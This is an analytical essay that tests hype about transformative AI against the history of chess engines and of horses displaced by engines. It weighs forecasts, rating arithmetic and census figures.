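# Judging hype about transformative AI by the history of earlier technologies

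## Hype, transformative AI and arguments from past technologies

People usually judge a new technology by comparing it with older ones, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been compared with chess engines, tractors, electric motors, power looms and railways. Those who expect AI to remake society point to steam power and the growth that followed it. Doubters point to inventions that spread slowly, eliminated fewer jobs than observers had feared, or ruined their investors. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sorted the public debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and concluded that the two camps disagree mostly about how technology develops over time, and much less about how AI systems work. Their conclusion is a good reason to look closely at the history, but it is a little overstated, since a test can settle whether an AI system can do a given task, whatever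 one believes about past technologies.

### What counts as hype

In everyday speech, hype means empty promotion. Lewis (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, describes it as "frenzy and fanfare" around something hollow, which the public will probably forget once the next big thing arrives. Some scholars think this meaning overlooks hype's important effects. *Towards mapping and defining critical hype studies*, a 2026 position paper, treats hype as a force that shapes which futures people consider possible and which get funded. Pollock and Williams, in *Hype not noise*, argue that it has become one of the structures the digital economy depends on.

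Those are theories about what hype does. To compare present claims with past ones, it is enough to define hype as public claims about a technology, hopeful or fearful, that run ahead of the evidence for them. A forecast of mass unemployment within five years or a promise of universal wealth is hype if nothing yet observed supports it. Hype can still come true. A prediction in 2016 that a machine would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have been far ahead of the evidence, but correct.

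### What "transformative" means

Definitions of transformative AI differ widely. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version gave three ways to qualify, none of which requires a machine that resembles a human mind. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists who develop some other technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Finally, it would qualify if it were itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as a weapon or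 a means of surveillance.

Readers often took the comparison between transformative AI and the industrial revolution too lightly. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed this on the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars, and more than in the so-called second and third industrial revolutions, so the arrival of electricity does not qualify as transformative by that standard.

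Other writers count electricity as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions too vague and proposed three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. At the lowest level, the change stays within one domain, as when nuclear weapons altered warfare. At the middle level, it reaches most important aspects of life, as with electricity or the internal combustion engine. Only the top level, "radically transformative", matches the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge a difficulty with this comparison, since historians do not agree that any single technology caused the industrial revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of them. They reply that AI may also count as a cluster, because one underlying method yields language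 systems, machine vision and robots.

Economists have tried to define transformative AI more exactly. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead requires that unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

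Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI is transformative if they define the word differently. Here, "transformative AI" means AI that would have an effect on society comparable to the industrial revolution's, which is close to Karnofsky's rough definition.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. He found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement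 and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In September, the rival company OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

More than a billion people use AI, but firms use it unevenly, and its economic effects so far are much less striking than its results in mathematics. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls the economic effects disappointing outside narrow applications such as coding and telemarketing. Productivity growth in the United States has picked up, but the economist Chad Syverson, in a paper for the think tank EIG (2026), is uncertain how much AI has contributed. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small, and coincided with a burst of business formation and job-changing during the pandemic. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing by now, and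 that this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts. Even a lasting rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, the case Syverson considers, would make productivity growth about one and a half times as fast as before, well short of three to five times.

### Four claims in one slogan

The day after the Riemann proof came out, Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, defended the phrase "changes everything" as an objective description. Romero cited the proof, Anthropic's record-breaking sale of shares to the public, and the most expensive investment boom yet. The proof is evidence of what AI can do, and the share sale and the boom are evidence of how much money people have invested. Romero gave no evidence of how many firms have changed the way they work or what has happened to anyone's job.

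The slogan combines several kinds of claim. A capability claim is about what a technology can do, or will be able to do by some date. An adoption claim is about how fast and how widely people will use it. A work claim is about jobs, wages and human skill, and an investment claim is about whether investors in the technology will earn a return. Writers more careful than Romero also combine several of these. In 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and other economists organised a statement warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years (capability), as reported in Forbes (2026). The statement adds that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and over a vastly shorter time (adoption, mostly), with large-scale job displacement among the risks (work). Its three main points don't include an investment claim.

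Nuclear fission's power was beyond doubt after 1945, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat nuclear weapons as a technology that changed war permanently. But fission never became a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its effects stayed largely within military affairs and infrastructure. A forecaster who correctly judged the bomb's power would still have been wrong to predict atomic engines in every workshop.

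The claims depend on one another, since people rarely adopt a machine that does not work, and a machine that nobody adopts will not displace many workers. But a later claim can still fail when the earlier ones hold. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe a conference at which economists had to assume that AI at the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and to work out what would follow. One participant, Ben Jones, found that even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people willing to use the results. The speed of everything that follows therefore remains an open question even when the capability claim is assumed to be true.

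### How an argument from a past technology works

People who argue from past technologies pick a reference class, the set of past cases to which they compare the new one, and infer that what happened in those cases will happen again. The inference is only as good as the premise, which people often leave unstated, that the new case is like the old ones in the respects that produced the outcome.

In *Better Future through AI*, Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues (2019) argue from the history of earlier technologies more openly than most. They compare AI with computing and the World Wide Web, and see four phases in the history of both. The first phase brought standards, with the open design of the IBM PC in 1981 and the HTML format for web pages. The second made the technologies easier to use, through graphical interfaces and style sheets. In the third, ordinary consumers took over, with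 the iPhone and social networks. In the fourth, each technology became infrastructure that people hardly notice. They put the AI of 2019 at the start of this path, where computing had been in the 1970s, and inferred that AI would pass through the four phases in the same order.

They say outright that AI is "not that different" from other recent technologies that began as research projects. The comparison has held up only in part. Chatbots made AI easy for untrained people to use from late 2022, before the industry had settled on common standards for connecting different companies' systems, so the second phase arguably overtook the first. Computing and the web were also both enormous successes, so comparing AI with them cannot show how often a promising technology stalls after its first phase.

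Karnofsky's 2016 essay makes a shorter argument of the same kind: two transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300, so it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. The history supports that modest conclusion but is much less useful for predicting dates. Two transitions in 10,000 years is one per 5,000 years, which puts the chance of one in any given twenty-year period at roughly 0.4 percent. Counting only the last 300 years, with their one transition, raises the chance to nearly 7 percent. The result changes more than sixteenfold depending on where the counting starts. Karnofsky did not rely on such a calculation. His estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years rested more on detailed discussions with AI researchers about recent progress.

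People can draw opposite conclusions from the same historical data. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, supplied much of the data behind *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that human and machine intelligence would merge in the 2040s. Kurzweil thought technological progress as a whole was growing exponentially, while Modis thought it was in the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then flattens at a ceiling. Fisher and Severini recount that Modis also fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it now stands near 92 percent. An S-curve was a sensible choice, because a share of the population cannot pass 100 percent, but the early data were not enough to locate the ceiling. To his credit, Modis had called the forecast notional,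 but it is still an example of a sceptic who consulted the past and expected too little.

### The argument that hype hides the past

Some critics think hype damages people's ability to compare AI with earlier technologies. Luke Fernandez, who writes about the history of technology, argued along these lines in Salon's *From “holy hype” to AI sentience, tech has a history of inflating its potential*, some months after ChatGPT appeared. On this view, excited talk draws attention to the machine's supposed powers and away from the people who profit from it and the people it harms. Samuel Morse opened the first American telegraph line with the words "What hath God wrought", and a congressman who had invested in the telegraph credited it with "almost super human agency". Such language did little to prepare anyone for the misinformation and imperial expansion that the telegraph later sped up. Then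 the awe wears off and the invention becomes ordinary. If people also forget how they once felt about it, the next invention will seem unprecedented, and they will see no point in looking back at the episodes that could help them judge the hype around it.

### What each case can test

No single episode tests all four claims. Chess engines test capability claims, because they went from weak to unbeatable in public view. They also test the fear that human skill loses its value once a machine is better. The replacement of horses by engines bears on one claim about work, that displacement comes suddenly after a long period in which little seems to happen. Power looms, telephone exchanges and cash machines test work claims about people, who, unlike horses, can retrain, move or bargain. Electric motors in factories test claims about adoption, specifically diffusion, the spread of a technology from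 its first users to the rest of the economy. Railways and the early internet test whether investors who are right about a technology also make money from it. Researchers' forecasts about AI since the 1950s mostly test claims about when machines will reach a given capability, and the predicted dates have been both too early and too late.

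## Chess engines and what happened after machines beat the best players

### A forecast that came true thirty years late

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their lecture. Simon, who delivered it, set the same deadline for a computer to prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics would value, and for most psychological theories to take the form of programs or qualitative statements. He conceded that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind, and he claimed only that several computers knew the rudiments of chess.

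A computer beat the world champion forty years after the lecture. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the machine, traces the programs that led to it. A program written at MIT in 1962 played credible chess and could examine 1,100 positions a second. In the 1970s, after Simon and Newell's deadline had passed, programs won a few amateur tournaments but were still far weaker than a grandmaster. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later built Deep Thought, which beat a grandmaster. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, defeated it easily in a two-game match in 1989, as Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recount in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. IBM hired two of its builders and renamed the machine Deep Blue. In February 1996 it won a game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½.

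Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, about 180,000 times as many as the MIT program. That is a doubling every two years for 35 years, roughly the pace at which computers in general were getting faster. The method had changed much less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that strong engines of this type combine an evaluation function with a search. The evaluation function scores a position by adding up features that people have chosen, such as the pieces left on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. The search plays out possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work by skipping the remaining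 replies to a move once the program has found one that refutes it.

Simon and Newell had expected something closer to human thought. In their lecture, they announced a theory of how people solve problems by rules of thumb, which programmers could use to simulate intuition and insight. *ComputerChess History*, written shortly before Kasparov's defeat, attributes the missed deadline to how badly early researchers underestimated human thinking and the difficulty of modelling it. Deep Blue's builders largely avoided modelling human thought.

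Simon never thought the forecast had failed. In an email exchange a year after the match, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was partly right, since machines did eventually do what he predicted in chess. They have also met the theorem prediction, most notably with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a date is part of a forecast, and the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had said it would. A chess professional who changed careers in 1957 to avoid competing with machines would have given up an entire working life in chess for no reason.

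### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number set so that the gap between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If *d* is a player's lead in rating points, the expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With no lead, the formula gives 50 percent. For an expected score of 90 percent, 10^(−d/400) must equal 1/9, so *d* is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 9, or about 382 points. A player with an expected score of 10 percent is about 382 points behind. An engine therefore has to gain about 763 points to go from 10 percent to 90 percent, which takes a little over 15 years at 50 points a year.

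The table follows such an engine against a champion whose strength does not change.

| Engine's rating lead | Engine's expected score | Time at 50 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −798 | 1% | 16 years before parity |
| −382 | 10% | 7.6 years before parity |
| 0 | 50% | parity |
| +382 | 90% | 7.6 years after parity |
| +798 | 99% | 16 years after parity |

Although the engine improves by the same amount every year, its expected score against the best human players rises much faster near parity. Sixteen years before parity, a year's progress raises the score by about 0.3 of a percentage point, too little to notice in a tournament. Around parity, a year's progress raises it by seven points. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, compares this period of chess history to the replacement of horses by mechanical engines.

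Fifty points a year is a fair approximation of how fast chess engines improved. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) uses a Swedish rating list to track the strength of the best engine available to players each year. The best engine was rated 2712 in 2002, about level with Kasparov in 1985, and 2872 in 2006, level with the highest rating in the paper's data for Magnus Carlsen, later the world's top player. That is a gain of 40 points a year. Software as strong as the one-off supercomputer that beat Kasparov therefore reached ordinary buyers between five and nine years after his loss.

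The 1997 match is weak evidence of when machines overtook the best players, because six games are far too few to measure small differences in strength. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. If it had lost the sixth game instead of winning it, the same calculation would have put it 58 points behind.

The best chess engines are now indisputably stronger than the best human players. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the top engines above 3600 and the highest human rating ever, Carlsen's, at 2882. A lead of 718 points gives the engine an expected score of 98.4 percent, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about three draws in a hundred games. Bilalić and colleagues equate a 700-point lead with a 99.9 percent chance of winning, but the rating formula gives an expected score of about 98 percent. Neither percentage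 is reliable to the decimal, because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, and few games link the engine and human rating scales.

### AlphaZero

For twenty years after Deep Blue, engines improved mainly because hardware got faster and programmers refined their hand-made rules for choosing moves. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself.

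Its neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses both. It runs many simulated continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and ends with a new and usually better set of move probabilities, π. When a game is over, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

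(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where *z* is the actual result, *p* the network's own move probabilities and θ its internal parameters. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as its instinctive choice of moves comes closer to what the search settled on after longer calculation. The third discourages extreme parameter values. The improved network then plays the next games, which supply better material for further training.

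Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after four hours of training. That famous figure is accurate, but 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the training games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years. In a hundred-game match, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

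With draws counted as half, that is a score of 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or two years of progress at 50 points a year. The software available to players improved much less. An open-source imitation, Leela Chess Zero, appeared in 2018, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers added their own neural network and took back first place. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new generation raised the strength of the best available engine by less than 30 points. The two numbers measure different things, since AlphaZero ran on unusual hardware and met one opponent under one set of conditions. Still, anyone who had judged the pace of chess progress from the announcement alone would have overestimated it.

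### Why mastery of chess did not bring general intelligence

Many people saw Kasparov's defeat as a sign of much more than better chess. Kasparov (2017) recalls in *Garry Kasparov: There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* that some compared it to the Wright brothers' flight or the moon landing. *Newsweek* had billed the match as the brain's last stand. IBM still says the victory heralded a future in which computers could simulate human thinking. Deep Blue itself went to the Smithsonian, but IBM credits it with advances in drug discovery, data mining and financial modelling. IBM sold computers, so it had a commercial interest in making such claims, and its history gives no figures for any of these benefits.

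Skill at chess is a sign of general ability in people, but it needn't be in a machine. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of research on cognitive training, found that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests. Given this link, it was reasonable to expect that a machine good enough to beat Kasparov would be good at other things too. But people play chess with the same general abilities they use for everything else, and an engine doesn't have to. Even in people, general ability seems to lead to chess skill more than the reverse, since the same review reports evidence against the idea that learning chess improves other abilities.

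John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). The expertise in these programs was specific to chess. A table of bonuses for well-placed knights has no use in medicine or law, and Silver and colleagues say that engines of this type could not be generalised without a great deal of human work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov adds that machines have a "steady hand". Part of their advantage is that they don't tire or lose concentration, which reveals little about how people think.

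AlphaZero only partly answers the objection. The same algorithm also mastered Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy trained on chess could not play Go. All three games also have features that are rare elsewhere: the rules are complete, a program can easily play millions of games, and the winner is clear. By contrast, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, an example from Simon and Newell's lecture, cannot try it out a million times and score the results.

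Deep Blue's 1997 victory is good evidence that success on one hard test, even a prestigious one, need not carry over to other tasks. But it gives doubters little evidence against AI systems that have learned from human writing and already do hundreds of unrelated tasks, such as drafting sick-leave policies.

### Human and engine as partners

A year after losing, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player consults an engine during the game. He called it advanced chess and describes it in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022). Others called the pairing of a player and an engine a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth.

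The best-known result came in 2005 at a freestyle tournament, where entrants could use any combination of people and computers. You On AI's *Garry Kasparov* recounts how two amateurs with a good method beat grandmasters who had strong machines. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the general rule Kasparov drew from this, that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Writers on business and technology have since repeated the rule, usually without mentioning that it is based on a result from 2005.

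The tournament's date matters because it fell between 2002 and 2006, when the best commercial engines were becoming as strong as the best human players. Two equally strong players can help each other if they make different kinds of mistakes, as humans and engines did then. Engines calculated short sequences almost perfectly but misjudged slow plans and blocked positions, so an alert human could learn when to distrust them.

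A human partner contributes only by overruling the machine or choosing among its suggestions. That helps if the human is right more often than the engine in the positions where they disagree. As engines improved, positions where the human was right became rarer and harder for the human to recognise. A grandmaster who dislikes a move by an engine rated 700 points higher should usually conclude that he has missed something. Kasparov came to hold nearly this view. In WIRED's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he says he would rather have an experienced nurse than a top professor work with a powerful medical AI, because the nurse would know to add only a little and the professor would want to challenge the machine.

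It is hard to say when humans stopped adding anything to the engines they played with. *The Rise and Fall* (2026), a compilation on a personal website, dates the end of the centaur period to about 2013. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the period's length at 15 or 20 years, according to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, and warned that the equivalent period in software engineering "may be very brief". If 2013 is roughly right, people remained useful partners for seven to eleven years after engines had equalled them. Chess does offer a precedent for human judgment keeping its value beside AI, but only for a time.

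Playing well with an engine also took a different skill from playing well alone. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments and tournaments between engines. They concluded that adopting AI made the players' traditional competitive abilities obsolete, even though people and machines complemented each other in some ways. This fits the 2005 result, in which amateurs beat grandmasters who had spent decades building an advantage that no longer counted for much in that kind of event.

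### What happened to the players

In ordinary tournaments, which bar engines, that advantage still decides who wins. Stafford reports that more people play chess than ever, with many more young players and especially young women, and that the world championship draws larger audiences in person and online, but he gives no figures. *AI in Chess* reports that Chess.com, the largest chess website, has 250 million users, but this is probably a count of accounts and so well above the number of people who play regularly. Chess has clearly become more popular despite unbeatable engines, but the cause is less clear, and it might have grown without them. The internet made opponents available at any hour, and much of the recent surge came in 2020, when people were shut indoors and *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, was a hit on television.

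The evidence about skill is firmer, because an engine can now grade any recorded move. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) measures how often world champions and their opponents chose the engine's top-rated move in games spanning 125 years. According to the World Economic Forum's summary, *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020), performance rises steeply until the early twenties, levels off with a peak at about 35, and later declines. Play also improved from generation to generation, and the whole curve shifted towards younger ages. This shift was associated more with the year players were born than with the year they were playing. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that digital training may be part of the reason, since it lets young players gain experience faster.

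Stafford points out that the improvement accelerates for players born after about 1980, and attributes this to their being the first to grow up with superhuman chess at home. The timing doesn't quite fit, because someone born in 1980 was already 22 when the best engine on sale reached a rating of 2712. As teenagers, these players did have databases of games, online opponents, and engines that were much better than they were, though not yet better than Kasparov.

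Bilalić and colleagues tested the effect of engines more directly and found a smaller one. They graded 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. The best players improved gradually, with no sudden jump when engines became strong. Their share of best moves rose by about 2 percent from the mid-1990s to 2010, compared with more than 8 percent in the champions' games. Only the juniors improved suddenly, in about 1999. The neural engines of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the elite. Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and went 125 games without a loss, but the measured quality of his moves in those years was slightly lower than in his best years in the early 2010s.

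Across the whole period, the top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best engine. Both rose over four decades, so they would correlate even if one had no effect on the other, and the study describes its evidence for the effect of the 1990s engines as largely circumstantial. Grading by engine also has a weakness, because professionals memorise engine-approved moves at home, often well past the first ten moves that the study leaves out, and these count as good decisions at the board.

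*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) tests whether chess computers caused players to improve. Dedicated chess computers went on sale in the West in the late 1970s, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union. Using records of more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, the paper finds that players who could get the computers improved more than similar players who could not. The computers took the place of human training partners, whom many players had trouble finding. They were imperfect substitutes because they do not make the idiosyncratic mistakes that people make, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit such mistakes.

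These machines were weak by later standards, and Bilalić and colleagues note that they helped only players weaker than the machines. In Go, even the best players had a great deal to learn from neural engines, because earlier programs had been far weaker than those players. Bilalić and colleagues describe research in which the quality of professional moves rose soon after a free neural engine appeared in 2017, except among Korean players doing military service without access to it. The studies suggest that machines raise human skill when the person can learn something new from them and practise with them, and that the size of the machine's lead seems to matter much less.

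Engines have also done harm. A phone now plays better than Deep Blue did, so anyone who can glance at one during a game can cheat, and a strong player may need only a hint or two. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than he had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did. Even unfounded suspicion does damage, because an innocent player has no good way to disprove it.

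A less visible problem is that players can come to depend on engines. Shahade (2026), in *Cognitive Ecstasy*, borrows the term "cognitive surrender" for the uncritical acceptance of a machine's answers, and thinks chess has struggled with it for decades. Broadcasts include an evaluation bar showing who is winning, so a beginner can feel wiser than the grandmasters playing. Shahade, herself a strong player, sees no harm in enjoying this, but sees a danger when players believe they are improving just because they can see the answers. Some coaches turn the engine off, while Shahade prefers to take a surprising computer move and work backwards until it makes sense. This is a practitioner's judgment, and nobody has measured how common the problem is, but it fits the older finding that people learn different things from a machine than from a human opponent.

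### The hopeful reading and its limits

Stafford presents this as a "message of hope" for people who fear AI. Machines have been better than humans at chess for decades, yet people still play and watch it. He thinks this is because the game's value never depended on performance alone. Spectators care about who the champion is and the effort behind the champion's skill, and players enjoy getting better. For the same reasons, Stafford expects people to keep attending concerts and reading novels by human authors, whatever machines can produce.

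Kasparov is the obvious person to cite for this view. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) calls himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era. But he kept his job. He remained world champion until 2000, when a human, Vladimir Kramnik, beat him, and he was still the top-rated player when he retired in 2005. The essay bases its optimism on other things, including self-driving cars, cancer vaccines and the example of the moon programme. Those arguments need their own evidence, because what happened in chess after 1997 does not support them.

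Stafford's reading fits poorly when customers are paying for the result. Chess audiences pay to watch two people struggle, and a machine does not offer that by playing better moves. But a company that needs its accounts done wants them to be correct, and few customers would pay extra for human effort. Moreover, most of the growth in chess is in people playing for pleasure. Those millions of players show that a machine's superiority need not spoil an activity, but they are not evidence about wages.

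In some chess work, as in ordinary work, the buyer wants an answer, and machines took over that work. Grandmasters used to analyse difficult positions for champions before big matches to find the best move. Today any professional consults an engine first. IBM says that as early as 2010 the challenger for the world title prepared with the help of one of its supercomputers. Kasparov recalls in the MIT Technology Review piece that he helped design the database software that made his own handwritten notebooks obsolete.

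Stafford could answer that buyers also value the human element in plenty of work outside sport and art, such as that of teachers, nurses or barristers, and that societies can choose to protect it. He does say that whether AI replaces jobs will depend on collective choices about values. Chess supports this point more than he notices. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be champion unless the rules barred it from competing, and the rules do bar it. Human champions still earn a living from chess because tournament organisers exclude computers, which play better, but most workers have no such rule to protect them.

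## Horses, engines and the argument that displacement comes suddenly

In *Horses*, a five-minute talk he posted on his website in December 2025, Jones argues that displacement usually seems sudden to whoever is overtaken, even though the machine has been improving steadily for a long time. By his account, engines improved by about 20 percent a decade for 200 years after 1700, and for most of that time "horses didn't notice at all". Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared. Chess engines overtook the best players over roughly fifteen years, after a long period of steady improvement. They gained 50 rating points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and by 2010 the same grandmaster could expect to lose 90 percent.

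Jones's last example is his own work at Anthropic. In 2024 he and other early employees were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new staff. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80 percent of the questions he used to get had disappeared. He hopes people will get "the two decades that horses did", but expects them to have much less time.

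A farmer choosing between a horse and an engine wants whichever is better value. Improvements to the engine don't affect the choice until it becomes better value than the horse, and from then on the farmer always picks it. Displacement can therefore be sudden even if the engine's progress doesn't accelerate, but only if the engine becomes the better choice for all the work at about the same time. If it overtakes the horse at one job this year and at another in fifteen years, displacement will be about as gradual as the progress behind it.

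Chess nearly meets that condition, because it is a single task, but even in chess ten years is too short. An engine that gained 50 points a year for ten years would only go from an expected score of 19 percent to 81 percent against the same player. Jones's starting date is also wrong. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, and the best engine on sale in 2000 was probably rated somewhat above 2600, judging by its 2002 successor. A player would have needed a rating of about 3000 to score 90 percent against that engine, and no human has reached 2900. His figure for 2010 is about right for a strong grandmaster.

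The Anthropic example is about one task within a job. Jones says answering questions was only part of his work, and he still had the job when he gave the talk. By then Claude was answering 30,000 questions a month, more than seven times as many as people had answered before, so most were probably questions nobody would have asked a colleague. The change was also less abrupt than the six-month figure suggests. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), which reproduces the talk, describes his chart as showing a gradual decline in the questions people answered, while Claude's total rose sharply from October 2024.

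### Counting the horses

The agricultural census counted horses and mules on American farms, and USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 census, gives the totals.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Change since the previous count shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 25.2 | |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −6.3 million (−25%) |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −5.0 million (−26%) |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −6.3 million (−45%) |
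| 1959 | 3.0 | −4.7 million (−61%) |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of horses and mules fell by 60 percent, not 90. The number of horses alone also fell by 60 percent, according to USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups*. It took from 1920 to 1959 for the number to fall by nearly 90 percent. Jones also says that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". That figure fits if it refers to horses per person, because the human population grew from 106 million to about 178 million over the same 39 years. But horses per person fell by only about two-thirds between 1930 and 1950.

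The losses were also steady, at roughly five or six million animals a decade. The percentage lost each decade grew mainly because fewer horses remained. Farm horses therefore had about four decades, twice as long as Jones hopes people will get.

Horses in towns and mines disappeared much faster than farm horses. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of how the tractor spread, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) cite a government estimate that there were 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The number fell by 89 percent in fifteen years, with most of the fall in the last five. Many of these horses did much the same work, pulling wagons and carriages through streets, so a motor vehicle that could replace one could replace most of the others. Jones's argument fits them much better than the farm horses he seems to have counted.

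The long period before horses declined was also somewhat less calm than Jones describes. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That drop was as sudden as any in Jones's talk. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought far more goods to the stations and horses carried them the last few miles. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920.

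Steam engines created more work for horses than they took away. Horses were finally replaced by cars, trucks and tractors, which could do the short journeys and field work that steam engines had left to them. Someone arguing in 1900 that engines would not replace horses could have cited a century of evidence, but would have been proved wrong within a generation.

### What set the tractor's pace

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough, harrow and drive stationary equipment with a belt, but they could not cultivate a field with crops growing in it, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. Later models took over the remaining jobs one by one. The Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of crops and power the implement it pulled. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on new models in 1932, made tractors useful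 for hauling. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms could not do without horses until the early 1940s.

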